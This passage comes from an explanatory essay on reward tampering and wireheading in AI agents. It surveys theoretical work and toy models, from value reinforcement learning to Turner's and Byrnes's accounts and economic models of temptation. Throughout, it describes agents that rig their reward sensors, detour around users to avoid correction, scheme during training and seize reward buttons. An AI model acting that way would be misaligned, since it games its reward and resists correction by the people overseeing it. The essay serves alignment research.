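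One of Hibbard's examples has a single hidden bit, which stays the same for three steps out of four and takes a random value on the fourth. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the bit's next value. It normally sees the bit, but it can also overwrite its own observation. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it fakes its observations, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5. Unlike Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker, Hibbard's agent has to predict the hidden bit rather than its observations, so faking them makes its job harder.

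Hibbard offers these as examples and does not claim to have proved the result for a broad class of agents. He notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe the world and would have no particular reason to keep its observations accurate. The designer must also describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. For example, the designer might specify that John Smith should be healthy and hope that something in the learned model matches that description. If nothing does, the agent fails or keeps looking.

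A goal stated in terms of the world also doesn't prevent tampering if the goal refers to the sensor. Everitt and Hutter divide the state of the world into an inner part, such as the position on the board, and a part that records what the agent has done to its reward signal. They show that an agent whose utility depends only on the inner part gains nothing by falsifying the signal. But a designer could write a utility function that equals the signal after any tampering, which would give the agent as much incentive to tamper as a reward maximizer has.

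Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017) presents a closely related design that builds on work by Daniel Dewey. Suppose a program in a box calculates how good a situation is from the agent's sense data. A reinforcement learner predicts the box's output and tries to make it large, so it will replace the box if it can. An observation-utility agent instead feeds each imagined future into its current box and follows the plan that scores best. A plan to replace the box scores badly unless the current box rates such futures highly. The two agents can contain the same box and differ only in how they use it. The design still needs a good box. If the box scores only observations, the agent can satisfy it by faking them, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker did.

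In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) explained why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would change his motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and his relationships with his wife and others close to him. He values these things now, so he counts the change as a loss. This reasoning requires a goal that refers to the world, a present self that judges the future, and an accurate model. Hibbard points out that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

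### When the goal has to be learned

A designer may not be able to write down a goal such as making people happy, or to find where the agent's internal model represents it. Reward is easier to provide. Value learning is meant to produce an agent that cares about the state of the world but learns which states are good from evidence such as rewards. If the agent can falsify that evidence, it may again have an incentive to tamper.

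Everitt and Hutter give a chess example in which the agent has two theories about what its principal, the person it works for, wants. Losing is worth −1 under u₁ and +1 under u₂, and a neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent believes u₁ with probability 2/3 and u₂ with probability 1/3. It can reach a neutral position or lose, and it can also set its reward sensor. If it loses and sets the sensor to read +1, the reading fits only u₂, so the agent concludes that its principal wanted it to lose and gives the action a value of 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent loses on purpose.

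In general, the agent values an action a by

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

where the sum runs over states s, rewards r and utility functions u. B is what the agent expects to happen and to observe, and C is its belief about which utility function is the true one, updated on the reward it sees. After seeing reward r in state s, it rules out every function that would have given s a different score. All the remaining functions give s a score of r, so their average is r as well, and the formula reduces to expected reward. This agent, which cares only about its principal's true wishes, behaves exactly like a reward maximizer.

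Everitt and Hutter's remedy, value reinforcement learning, permits an action only if, in every state it might lead to, the agent's forecast of the reward it will observe matches the forecast implied by its beliefs about the true utility function. The rigged loss fails this test because the agent is certain that it will observe +1, while its beliefs about what its principal wants give +1 a probability of only 1/3. An unrigged loss passes, but its expected value is (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

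The restriction works because the agent cannot expect a permitted action to shift its beliefs about the true goal in either direction. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) had proposed a similar principle, since an agent that learns values already has some and may steer the learning to suit them. Everitt and Hutter compare the principle to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside should not change how likely you think it is that there is milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. For permitted actions the formula becomes V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), which no longer includes the reward.

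Everitt and Hutter also tested this in a small program with 20 states, combining five situations with four ways of treating the reward signal. The reward maximizer always chose a state that reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the restriction allowed the other agent only honest states. The theory covers a single action and a single reward, and they leave longer sequences for future work. The designer also has to give the agent two sets of beliefs that agree whenever nobody has tampered with the reward signal. In the experiment, two well-chosen honest states were enough to derive one set from the other, but there were only ten possible utility functions.

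The restricted agent avoids the rigged loss only because its designers have limited the actions it can choose from. The formula that ranks its actions is unchanged and would still give the rigged loss a value of 1, so the agent would take it if the restriction were lifted, whereas a current-utility agent would still decline it.

### An agent that won't be corrected

A realistic agent declines tampering because it judges the future by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues note that, for the same reason, it will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken initial utility function. Their later work on reward tampering illustrates this on a grid with rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing the user's square corrects the reward function, and stepping on two other squares flips the rewards for rocks and diamonds.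 An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A current-utility agent leaves those two squares alone, but it also walks around the user to avoid being corrected and keeps gathering rocks.

The ignorant agent does best here. It leaves the payments alone too, and since it ignores how a correction would change its later behaviour, it doesn't avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents is more important than letting the user change it. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent of this kind treats the people who set and enforce its goals as one more part of the environment to shape.

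Researchers have also looked for goals that accept correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a goal interruptible if it accepts updates and the possibility of an update through an approved channel never changes which actions are best. Under the paper's definitions, a goal encourages goal tampering if the best actions change when the value of continuing with a new goal is capped at the value of continuing with the old one. A current-utility agent has no incentive to tamper, because a new goal can never make its future better as judged by its present goal.

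The agent may also modify itself to stop learning. Suppose it updates its utility function as it learns what people want, but plans each step by its current function. It can foresee that its later self will act on a different function and make choices that look worse by the current one. Wanting to stop learning is a preference for commitment, since the agent would rather its later self had fewer options, but it would remove the learning that its designers built in. Everitt and Hutter's agent avoids the problem because it values actions by what it will believe after seeing the evidence.

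Exploration usually reduces utility in the short run, so a realistic agent may likewise turn itself into one that doesn't explore. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) reports work by Wang and co-authors in which changes that improve an agent's performance now can damage the conditions it needs to learn later. Such an agent may change itself until feedback has little effect, even if it isn't defending its goals.

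### Declining the option without wanting it gone

The chess player's numbers also show how much an agent values having the reset command. Without the command, all three agents value their situation at 5. With it, the hedonistic agent values its situation at 10, so it would give up as much as 5 to keep the command. The current-utility agent values using the command at only 1.4, so its situation is still worth 5. It would not object if an engineer removed the command, but it would not give up any value to have it removed.

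Everitt and colleagues show in an appendix that this holds beyond the example. Any plan in a world with self-modification is worth the same to the realistic agent as a corresponding plan in a world without it, and at least one of the best plans never modifies anything. The best achievable value is therefore the same in both worlds. Similarly, Hibbard's remark about methamphetamine explains why he would turn the drug down but gives him no reason to want it locked away.

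The agent is indifferent only to changes that it would make itself. It would place some value on a lock that also kept other people from editing its goals, as the rock-gathering agent's detour around the user suggests. If the lock also blocked harmless improvements, such as faster code, that would be a small loss.

The ignorant agent is also indifferent to having the command, because it doesn't foresee that the reset would change how it plays. It values its situation at 5 with or without the command, but may then use the command and end up with 1.4. Economists call such an agent naive. If an engineer offered to remove the command, this agent and the current-utility agent would both be indifferent, so the engineer could not tell them apart by their answers.

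Aside from any wish to guard against its own mistakes, the current-utility agent has neither of the diner's reasons for avoiding the hamburger. When the time comes to choose, it will rank the options exactly as it does now, and it won't be tempted by the reset.

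## Trained agents may want reward a little and other things more

The reward maximizer and the current-utility agent are designs in which someone has written down what the agent wants. Most working systems get their aims from training, and researchers disagree about what those aims turn out to be. A trained system might care about things in the world and also, to some degree, about reward itself. Neither design describes such a mixed agent.

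### Reward as something that changes the agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner makes the best-known case that training will not usually produce reward optimizers. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He argues that reward can change what an agent wants without becoming the thing it wants.

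Turner's example is a person who eats pizza with friends after work. The taste releases reward in the brain, which then performs credit assignment, identifying the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and making them more likely in similar situations. The person may have been thinking that the pizza shop was nearby, or that it would be fun to see friends. If they weren't thinking about reward, credit assignment doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward. If they ate the pizza because it would activate their reward circuitry, credit assignment would strengthen that thought, and they might gradually come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this is a path to wireheading, but he thinks learning can take many other paths.

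He then applies this to an AI that puts trash in a trash can while a person presses a button to reward it. The AI's processing is probably about the trash, so the reward strengthens whatever helps it recognise trash, pick it up and put it away. Later, the AI learns that the button produces its reward. Pressing the button would train it to press the button more, but its past training has given it no reason to want that. If it can foresee that pressing the button would lead it to stop putting trash away, it has a reason not to press it.

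That last step is the current-utility agent's reasoning. Turner also explains where the agent's goals come from, and argues that training will usually instil goals that make refusing to wirehead the sensible choice. He thinks this is also why people don't usually wirehead.

One objection is that training favours agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution favoured genetic fitness, yet produced people who care about other things. He adds that training also favours anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours an interest in red objects just as strongly as an interest in reward. These replies show that the objection doesn't settle the matter, but they don't show that reward optimizers are unlikely.

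Theorems also guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, estimates how good each state is and repeatedly passes that value back to the states that lead to it. If an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, its value would eventually reach the agent's present location, and the agent would set off to get it. Turner thinks these guarantees are irrelevant to real agents, because an AI that tried every action at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself.

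The argument is weakest early in training, when the AI might press the button by chance and be rewarded for it. Turner advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can model the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine away from children too young to understand addiction. The order in which the AI learns things also matters, because an AI that does not yet care about trash would have no reason to refuse, even if it had never pressed the button.

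Turner expects generally intelligent trained agents to have "secondary, relatively weaker values around reward", because they will start thinking about reward only after they have learned to think about their tasks. He says he holds this view weakly. As evidence from people, he suggests that most would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure.

### How far Turner's argument reaches

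Turner's essay claimed that reward reinforces whatever computation preceded it. In November 2022, he withdrew this as a general claim about policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's policy directly, as Africa and Ting's training did. He now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In September 2023, he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not build a model of the world to plan with. He had also not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers make today's chatbots and coding agents.

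Even a model-free method can produce an agent that pursues reward. Suppose a small neural network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward, and the rewarding lever sometimes changes. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after a change, until further training slowly alters its habit. If the network can see its own past rewards, the same training method teaches it to switch levers after a few failures, and it continues to do this after training stops. This second network pursues reward, but that does not show that it would tamper with its reward signal, because its task is to find the rewarding lever.

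### A planner and a process that edits its desires

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to learn how to make AI safe, covers agents outside Turner's scope. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, which Turner quotes, he considers agents that learn a model of the world and use it to plan. He divides such an agent into a planner, which chooses the plans it finds most desirable, and a process that edits the planner's desires to match the reward.

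Byrnes pictures this process as a little demon inside the planner's head. If the planner rates something at 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the rating. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it follows a crude rule, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever the planner is thinking about. The planner's desires are the value function, a learned estimate of future reward, and the demon is the algorithm that updates it.

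The planner uses its current desires to judge each plan, like Demski's observation-utility agent, but the demon keeps adjusting those desires. Over time, the planner and the demon together get better at obtaining reward, but the planner is generally not trying to maximize it.

The planner's desires attach to concepts in its model of the world. Once it knows that it has a reward signal, "my reward" is another such concept, and the demon may make it desirable. Byrnes distinguishes two possible results:

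- An agent with a weak wireheading drive wants more reward, other things being equal.
- An agent with a strong wireheading drive cares about nothing except reward.

He later described the strong drive slightly differently, as a willingness to do anything for more reward. If a wireheading drive is roughly a desire to feel good, nearly everyone has the weak drive but hardly anyone has the strong one.

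Byrnes expects a learning agent to have the weak wireheading drive by default. Sometimes the planner will be thinking about its reward when an unexpected reward arrives, and the learning process will then give that thought some of the credit. Preventing this entirely would probably take special techniques, such as finding the concept of reward inside the agent and disconnecting it from its desires. The strong drive is easy to avoid, because the agent only has to learn to want at least one other thing.

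An agent that cared a great deal about reward and very slightly about trash would lack the strong drive, but it would probably still tamper whenever it could. Byrnes gives three reasons why an agent's desire for reward may stay small. First, if the demon credits whatever came just before a surprise, the reward signal arrives slightly too late to get credit. The second reason is what he calls "finders keepers". A child learns that candy is good and later finds out that candy causes certain signals in her brain. She already expects the reward from candy, so it no longer surprises her, the demon does nothing, and she never comes to want the signals themselves. Third, the demon may credit simple sights and tastes more readily than abstract ideas, although Byrnes is unsure how this works in the brain.

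Byrnes also thinks the demon should correct the planner's desires only imperfectly. The desires start out random, so they need some correction to be useful. But if they came to match the reward exactly, they would match it for tampering too, and the agent would wirehead. On this account, an agent's desires are mixed partly because its learning is incomplete. Byrnes also mentions that an agent with the weak drive to wirehead might modify itself to have the strong one.

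### Reading about cocaine and taking it

Byrnes illustrates the difference between expecting reward and wanting it with his own attitude to cocaine. He has never taken it, but he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, and he has read neuroscience papers about how it acts on the brain. Yet the thought of taking it leaves him mostly neutral. Reading changed his beliefs but not his desires, because the process that changes desires responds strongly to rewards a person experiences and hardly at all to reports of them.

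Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner is tempted by the delusion box once it believes the box probably exists. Byrnes's planner could be certain that tampering would bring an enormous reward and still have no interest in doing it. Its interest begins when it first tries tampering, which supports Turner's advice to keep the button out of reach early on. But an agent kept from the button has to learn the effects of tampering without trying it. People can learn about addiction by seeing what happens to others, but an agent that trains alone would need a substitute.

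Hibbard refuses addictive drugs. Byrnes notes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that some people go further and change what they find rewarding. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effect. Byrnes sees this as good for the person but worrying in an AI, because it is hard to reason about the eventual aims of an agent that edits its own reward function.

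### Is wireheading an attractor?

Byrnes wrote the 2025 essay in reply to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. They expect an "era of experience" in which AI systems learn mostly from their own actions. The rewards would come from measurable signals such as a user's heart rate or exam results, and user feedback would adjust them. Byrnes thinks such a system would probably be dangerous, but he does not assume that it would wirehead. A reader challenged him on this in the comments.

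They discussed an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. A wire behind the wall carries the signal. Byrnes expects the agent to want the button pressed, because in its experience the press comes just before the reward. It would probably seize the button if it could. But it wouldn't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire, even if it knew exactly how such buttons worked.

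The reader found this too delicate. A very simple agent would be satisfied with videos of the button being pressed, a smarter one would care about the real button, and a slightly smarter one still would notice the wire and follow it to its own reward circuit. The reader thought people avoid wireheading because evolution has already shaped what they care about. An agent that relied only on its own learning would tend to fall into wireheading.

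Byrnes replied that a video would bring no reward, so an agent that keeps learning would lose interest in it. He agreed that wireheading is an attractor like addiction, since an agent that tries it will want to do it again. But whether the agent tries it in the first place depends on its existing desires. An agent that valued having the real button pressed above everything else would see short-circuiting the wire as both destroying what it cared about and brainwashing itself.

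They agree on what happens after the first try but disagree about whether greater understanding would lead an agent to try. The cocaine example doesn't settle this, because evolution might have given Byrnes his indifference too. The button example also shows that an agent can tamper without any interest in the reward signal. An agent that seized the button would interfere with how the reward is produced, but it would do so because it had come to want the button, whereas Turner's AI had learned to care about the trash.

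An agent might also seize the button to protect its other goals. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the 2022 essay, said that the trash-collecting AI would probably want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change its values.

### How hard the training searches

The AI researcher Leo Gao agrees with Turner that trained agents don't automatically aim at reward, but he disagrees about what this means for wireheading. Gao focuses on the training algorithm, which searches for policies that earn a high reward. Since the agent runs on a computer in the same world it acts on, some possible policies overwrite the reward register or bypass the program that calculates the reward. These policies earn the most reward, so a sufficiently powerful training algorithm will tend to select them.

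The selected policy could want something other than reward itself, such as for a particular register to hold a large number or for a certain transistor to misfire. Gao points out that these are preferences about the physical world, like a preference for clean floors. Whether training finds such a policy depends on how powerful the algorithm is, how easy tampering is, and which kinds of policy the algorithm favours.

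Gao applies the same picture to people. The brain's reward circuitry corresponds to the training algorithm, and the rest of the brain, which a person identifies with, corresponds to the policy. The person knows that electrodes in the brain would produce the most reward, but the circuitry is much simpler and can't respond to this possibility until the electrodes are in place. People can therefore avoid such rewards before the circuitry responds to them. They become addicted when they fail to foresee what a drug will do, and the circuitry then changes what they want.

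The main objection to Gao's argument is that training can strengthen only what the agent does, so if the agent never tampers, the high reward for tampering has no effect on it. Gao replied that this assumes a weak training algorithm that only makes small adjustments to the current policy. A stronger algorithm might use its own model of the world to decide which policies to try. Similarly, a person's reward circuitry could do a little planning and steer them towards something they had not yet recognised as addictive.

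A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the agent tries tampering. Suppose that honest work earns 0.5, tampering earns 1, and the agent tampers with probability p. Let training adjust the log-odds of tampering, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a simple policy-gradient method with a step size of 1. The average change per attempt is

p(1 − p)(1 − 0.5)

If the agent initially tampers one time in ten, it will be tampering half the time after about 27 attempts. If it starts at one time in a million, reaching half takes more than two million attempts. Tampering eventually becomes dominant from any starting probability above zero, but a probability of zero stays at zero however long training lasts. Real networks are more complicated, since what they learn on one task can make tampering more or less likely on another.

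### Which motives training selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) tries to account for both the effects of reward and the agent's starting point. In this model, a motive gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. How likely a motive is to emerge also depends on what the system was like before training and on which motives a neural network learns easily. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian updating, in which a prior belief and new evidence both affect the conclusion.

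Very different motives can do equally well under this kind of selection. A reward-seeker pursues reward directly. A schemer behaves well in training so that it can keep its influence and later use it for some long-term goal. Mallen and Shlegeris call the remaining possibility a kludge, a collection of narrower motives that together earn just as much reward. For example, a coding system might care about passing the tests and pleasing the model that grades its answers, without caring about reward.

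Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training to find the best possible set of motives. Many current models probably never discover some of the cheating strategies that would earn them more reward, so they stay closer to how they behaved before reinforcement learning. The motives developers intended might therefore survive, supplemented by weaker, unintended ones that earn reward where the intended ones fall short. If one of those weaker motives were a desire for reward, the system would be a mixed agent. They also mention a "wireheader", which cares about patterns of activity inside itself that training has tied to success, much like happiness in humans.

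Training on varied tasks may favour reward-seeking. An agent with narrow motives may have none that apply to a new kind of task, even if it can work out what would earn reward there, whereas an interest in reward is useful on every task. Turner raised a similar possibility earlier. If an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, while each specialised skill is reinforced only by its own task.

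*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a simple mathematical model of this idea. On each attempt, the agent either reasons about how it will get reward or relies on a skill specific to the task. The more successful approach becomes more common, the agent gets better at whichever approach it uses, and some of what it learns carries over to similar tasks. With only one task, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it works better from the start or improves much faster. With enough different tasks, it can dominate even if it is rare at first. The rarer it is at first, the more task variety is needed, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

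This result depends on reasoning about reward working better on average than the specialised skills and carrying over to other tasks at least as well. The model also assumes that improving at one approach does not improve the other, which its author considers unrealistic. "Reward-seeking" here is also different from wireheading. In an exchange with Byrnes, the author said that a perfectly helpful agent could be a reward-seeker in this sense, for instance by asking itself what a good judge would reward. More varied training might therefore produce agents that think about reward more often but don't necessarily tamper with it.

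The kind of reward an agent wants also affects whether it would tamper. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an agent that wants reward for its current episode, the stretch of activity that shares a reward, would exploit a bug that let it overwrite that reward. An agent that wants to stay in use might leave the bug alone to avoid getting caught. Redwood Research expects real systems to have less clear-cut versions of these motives. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) judges the first motive most likely. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) finds the misaligned behaviour of current systems "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like what these motives would produce.

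The starting point of training may matter more than these theories suggest. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) finds that what a model ends up learning can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try first, which fits Turner's worry about an early press of the button. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters before reinforcement learning begins, and that later training brings out and refines one of them. If that character resembles a person, it may already have a person's mixture of motives, including some liking for reward, before it receives any reward.

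In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (Mallen, 2026), Mallen has since written that the selection model omits an important influence. AI systems may also change their motives by reflecting on them, and he writes that this could be the main influence on what advanced systems want. Reflection could strengthen or weaken a small desire for reward, and none of these models predicts which.

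### What a mixed agent depends on

In Turner's main argument, an AI that cares only about trash and foresees the effect of the button is a current-utility agent with a learned goal, not a mixed agent. It would be mixed only if Turner is also right that intelligent agents will acquire weaker values around reward, a claim he holds less firmly.

Gao's argument doesn't require a conflict either. A strong enough training algorithm may select a policy that wants only a full reward register, while under a weak algorithm the agent may never develop an interest in its reward. His account of people does involve a conflict, but it is between a person and the circuitry that trains them, and the person need not want the reward beforehand.

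Byrnes's account leads most directly to an agent that wants both reward and other things. Such an agent must have a concept of its own reward, get credit at least occasionally for thinking about it, and also learn to want other things. Its learning must stop before its desires match its reward exactly. These conditions seem easy for a capable planning agent to meet, but they don't determine how strongly it will want reward.

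A system with a kludge of motives may never have to weigh one against another. For example, it might care about reward when it writes code and about the user when it chats. Motives conflict only if they apply to the same choice, as they would if the trash-collecting AI wanted both a clean room and a little reward, and could reach the reward button.

Even then, the desire for reward may be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares such a desire to hunger, which people can now satisfy relatively cheaply. An AI's unintended desire need not be dangerous in itself, but it becomes dangerous if the best way to satisfy it is to get around the developers' control. A developer might therefore give the AI the small reward it wants, so it has less reason to reach for the button.

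## When mixed motives count as temptation

Whether an agent with mixed motives wants the reward button gone depends on how its two motives combine, though it seems natural to call the button a temptation for such an agent.

Suppose an agent will choose between working and tampering with its reward register. Let u be how well an option serves the agent's goal in the world, and let v be how strongly the prospect of reward pulls the agent towards that option. Work has u = 10 and v = 2, because it earns some reward too. Tampering has u = 0 and v = 9. Before the agent chooses, an engineer offers to lock the register, which would reduce the menu from {work, tamper} to {work}.

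### Five agents and a lock

The reward maximizer considers only v, and the current-utility agent, whose goal here concerns the world, considers only u. The fixed-sum agent, the simplest kind of mixed agent, uses u + v at all times. The Gul–Pesendorfer agent also picks the option with the highest u + v, but it values the menu at that total minus the v of the most tempting option, as the diner did at lunch. The Strotz agent plans by u and knows that its later self will choose by v.

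| Agent | {work} | {work, tamper} | {tamper} | Choice from {work, tamper} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | 2 | 9 | 9 | Tamper |
| Current-utility agent | 10 | 10 | 0 | Work |
| Fixed-sum agent | 12 | 12 | 9 | Work |
| Gul–Pesendorfer agent | 10 | 3 | 0 | Work |
| Strotz agent | 10 | 0 | 0 | Tamper |

Each agent has its own scale, so we can't compare numbers across rows. Only the last two agents want the lock. The Strotz agent would give up as much as 10 for it, because without it its later self will tamper. The Gul–Pesendorfer agent would do the work even without the lock, since 12 is more than 9, but resisting temptation would lower its utility by 9 − 2 = 7, so it would give up as much as 7 for the lock. The fixed-sum agent also compares 12 with 9 and does the work, but it would give up nothing for the lock.

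Now suppose the agent discovers a way to tamper that yields more reward, so that v for tampering rises from 9 to 15. The fixed-sum agent's three values become 12, 15 and 15. It now welcomes the option to tamper, and would give up as much as 3 to stop the engineer from locking the register. The Gul–Pesendorfer agent also tampers, because 15 is greater than 12, but its values become 10, 0 and 0, so it would now give up as much as 10 to have the engineer lock the register.

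### Why stable weights are not enough

The fixed-sum agent, like the eater in textbook decision theory, values a menu by its best item, so an extra option can't make it worse off. The same is true of any agent with one fixed ranking of outcomes, however many motives went into that ranking.

Changing the weights doesn't create temptation either. Suppose the agent ranks options by u + λv, where λ is the weight on reward. Work then scores 10 + 2λ and tampering scores 9λ, and the two are equal when λ is 10/7, or about 1.43. Below that weight, the agent works and is indifferent to the lock. Above it, the agent tampers and wants the register left open. It doesn't want the lock at any weight, so an agent with only Byrnes's weak wireheading drive is not tempted.

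In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a person has no preference for commitment if and only if u is constant, v is constant, or u is a positive multiple of v plus a constant. The fixed-sum agent meets the second condition. The function u represents what an agent wants ahead of time, as shown by its ranking of menus with a single item, and the fixed-sum agent ranks those by the whole sum, 12 against 9. Its interest in reward is therefore already included in u, which leaves v constant. The third condition does not hold in cases of tampering, because it requires the pull of reward always to agree with the goal, and in tampering the two disagree.

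So temptation needs something besides a second motive. The agent may evaluate its options differently ahead of time than at the moment of choice, like the Strotz agent, or it may lose utility by resisting, like the Gul–Pesendorfer agent. Reward maximizers usually do neither, although Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner can do the first because its planning window moves forward over time.

### What choices can reveal

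The fixed-sum agent and the Gul–Pesendorfer agent both pick the option with the highest u + v, so they make the same choice from every menu. When tampering has a v of 15, both tamper. An engineer would see the same choices in both logs, even though one agent would have given something up to keep the register open and the other would have given something up to have it locked.

We can infer even less than this from the logs. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, show that if an agent's choices from menus fit a model of the Gul–Pesendorfer kind, they fit it with any u, because adjusting v can keep u + v the same. In the original example, u + v is 12 for work and 9 for tampering. Those sums don't change if work has a u of 0 and a v of 12, and tampering has a u of 9 and a v of 0, so an agent with these values also works every time. But it values {tamper}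 at 9 and {work, tamper} at 0. For this agent, honest work is the temptation, and it would like an engineer to lock it into tampering. Such an agent would be strange, but we can't rule it out from its behaviour on the job.

Choices between menus separate all these agents, but Dekel and Lipman prove that for every Gul–Pesendorfer agent, some agent that merely risks giving in ranks all menus the same way. This second agent is a Strotz agent whose later self maximizes v + A × u, where A is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and the agent doesn't know that value in advance. In the example, work scores 2 + 10A and tampering scores 9, so the later self works only if A is at least 0.7. That happens 30 per cent of the time, so the menu is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.

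The Gul–Pesendorfer agent also values the menu at 3. It always works but loses 7 by resisting temptation, while the other agent has no such loss and tampers 70 per cent of the time. Both would give up 7 for the lock, so an engineer who learns how much an agent would give up for a lock still doesn't know how often it would tamper without one.

To tell them apart, an experimenter has to observe both kinds of choice. Lipman and Pesendorfer wrote in 2011 that they knew of no study that had tried to document self-control in this sense. *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (2018) reports one, in which people doing a tedious task were tempted to read a story. The experimenter first asked whether they preferred menus with or without access to the story. A random draw then decided whose preferences took effect, so some people who had wanted the restriction faced the choice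 anyway. Judged by their menu preferences, a quarter to a third of participants were self-control types, who would restrict their options even though they expected to resist. The same design would suit an AI system. An experimenter could ask it whether to lock the register, and then sometimes leave the register open regardless of the answer.

### What could tempt a learning agent

The diner's hunger is weak in the morning and strong at noon. A learning agent would need something else to produce the gap or the cost. Economists built their models for people, so applying them to machines is conjecture, but three candidates are worth testing against the definition.

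The first is a change in desires after exposure. Byrnes expects that an agent that tries tampering once will want to do it again. This fits the definition of addiction in *Harmful Addiction* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2007). Consumption is compulsive if it differs from what the person would have chosen had commitment been available, and a good is addictive if consuming it leads to more compulsive consumption of the same good. In Lipman and Pesendorfer's version, past consumption determines a weight σ on the temptation, and the person maximizes u + σv.

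Let σ be 1 before the agent has ever tampered and 2 afterwards. Before, the agent works, and the menu {work, tamper} is worth 3. Afterwards, work scores 10 + 4 = 14 and tampering scores 18, so the agent tampers and the menu is worth 18 − 18 = 0. The menu {work} is worth 10 in both cases, so the agent would give up 7 for the lock before tampering and 10 afterwards. Its goal in the world hasn't changed. This meets the definition of temptation, and exposure has made the temptation stronger.

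Byrnes's attitude to cocaine is closer to a σ of 0 before the first try. Such an agent values both menus at 10, so tampering does not tempt it yet. If it foresees the effect of exposure, it has an extra reason to decline, because by tampering today it would lose both today's work and tomorrow's.

The agent may still want the lock if it sometimes acts at random, as many learning agents do to explore. Suppose it has ten jobs to do, each worth 10, and a 5 per cent chance on each of tampering with the register at random. If tampering once makes it tamper constantly from then on, it can expect to achieve about 76 out of 100. If tampering once did not change its desires, it could expect 95. A lock would save it about 24, of which 5 would be lost to the random tampering itself and 19 to the change in its desires.

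All of this assumes that exposure changes the pull of reward but not the goal. Byrnes's planner has only one set of desires, which the learning process edits, so tampering might change the desires it plans with as well as those it acts on. Suppose the fixed-sum agent will go through training tonight that raises its v for tampering from 9 to 15. By its present weights, {work} is worth 12 but {work, tamper} is worth 9, because tomorrow it will tamper, so this evening it would give up 3 for a lock. Tomorrow it will value {work, tamper} at 15 and {work} at 12, so it would give up 3 to have the lock removed.

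By the definition, tampering is a temptation this evening but not tomorrow. However, the training threatens the agent, and cancelling it would serve the agent as well as the lock would. So the case is better described as goal change. One can tell the two apart by offering the lock again later, before the next choice. The agent will still want it if its goal has survived and refuse it if its goal has changed. The goals of Gul and Pesendorfer's addicts survive, since for some settings of the model they periodically check into rehab.

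A habit that competes with a planner would produce a gap without changing what the planner wants. Dekel and Lipman describe a model by the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and Vijay Krishna in which a tempted self makes the choice with a fixed probability and an untempted self makes it the rest of the time. In a learning agent, the untempted self could be a planner that judges options by u, and the tempted self could be a quick, learned habit that repeats whatever earned reward before. If the habit takes over 30 per cent of the time, the planner values {work, tamper} at 0.7 × 10 = 7 and would give up 3 for the lock. If the habit always takes over, the agent is the Strotz agent.

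This candidate passes the test most cleanly, since the planner never comes to value tampering. But the planner must know about the habit, because a naive planner values both menus at 10 and is wrong about the outcome 30 per cent of the time. The planner must also be the part of the agent that answers the engineer, because a habit that valued only reward would refuse the lock. Unless the habit carries over from similar tasks, the agent must have tampered before and received reward for it.

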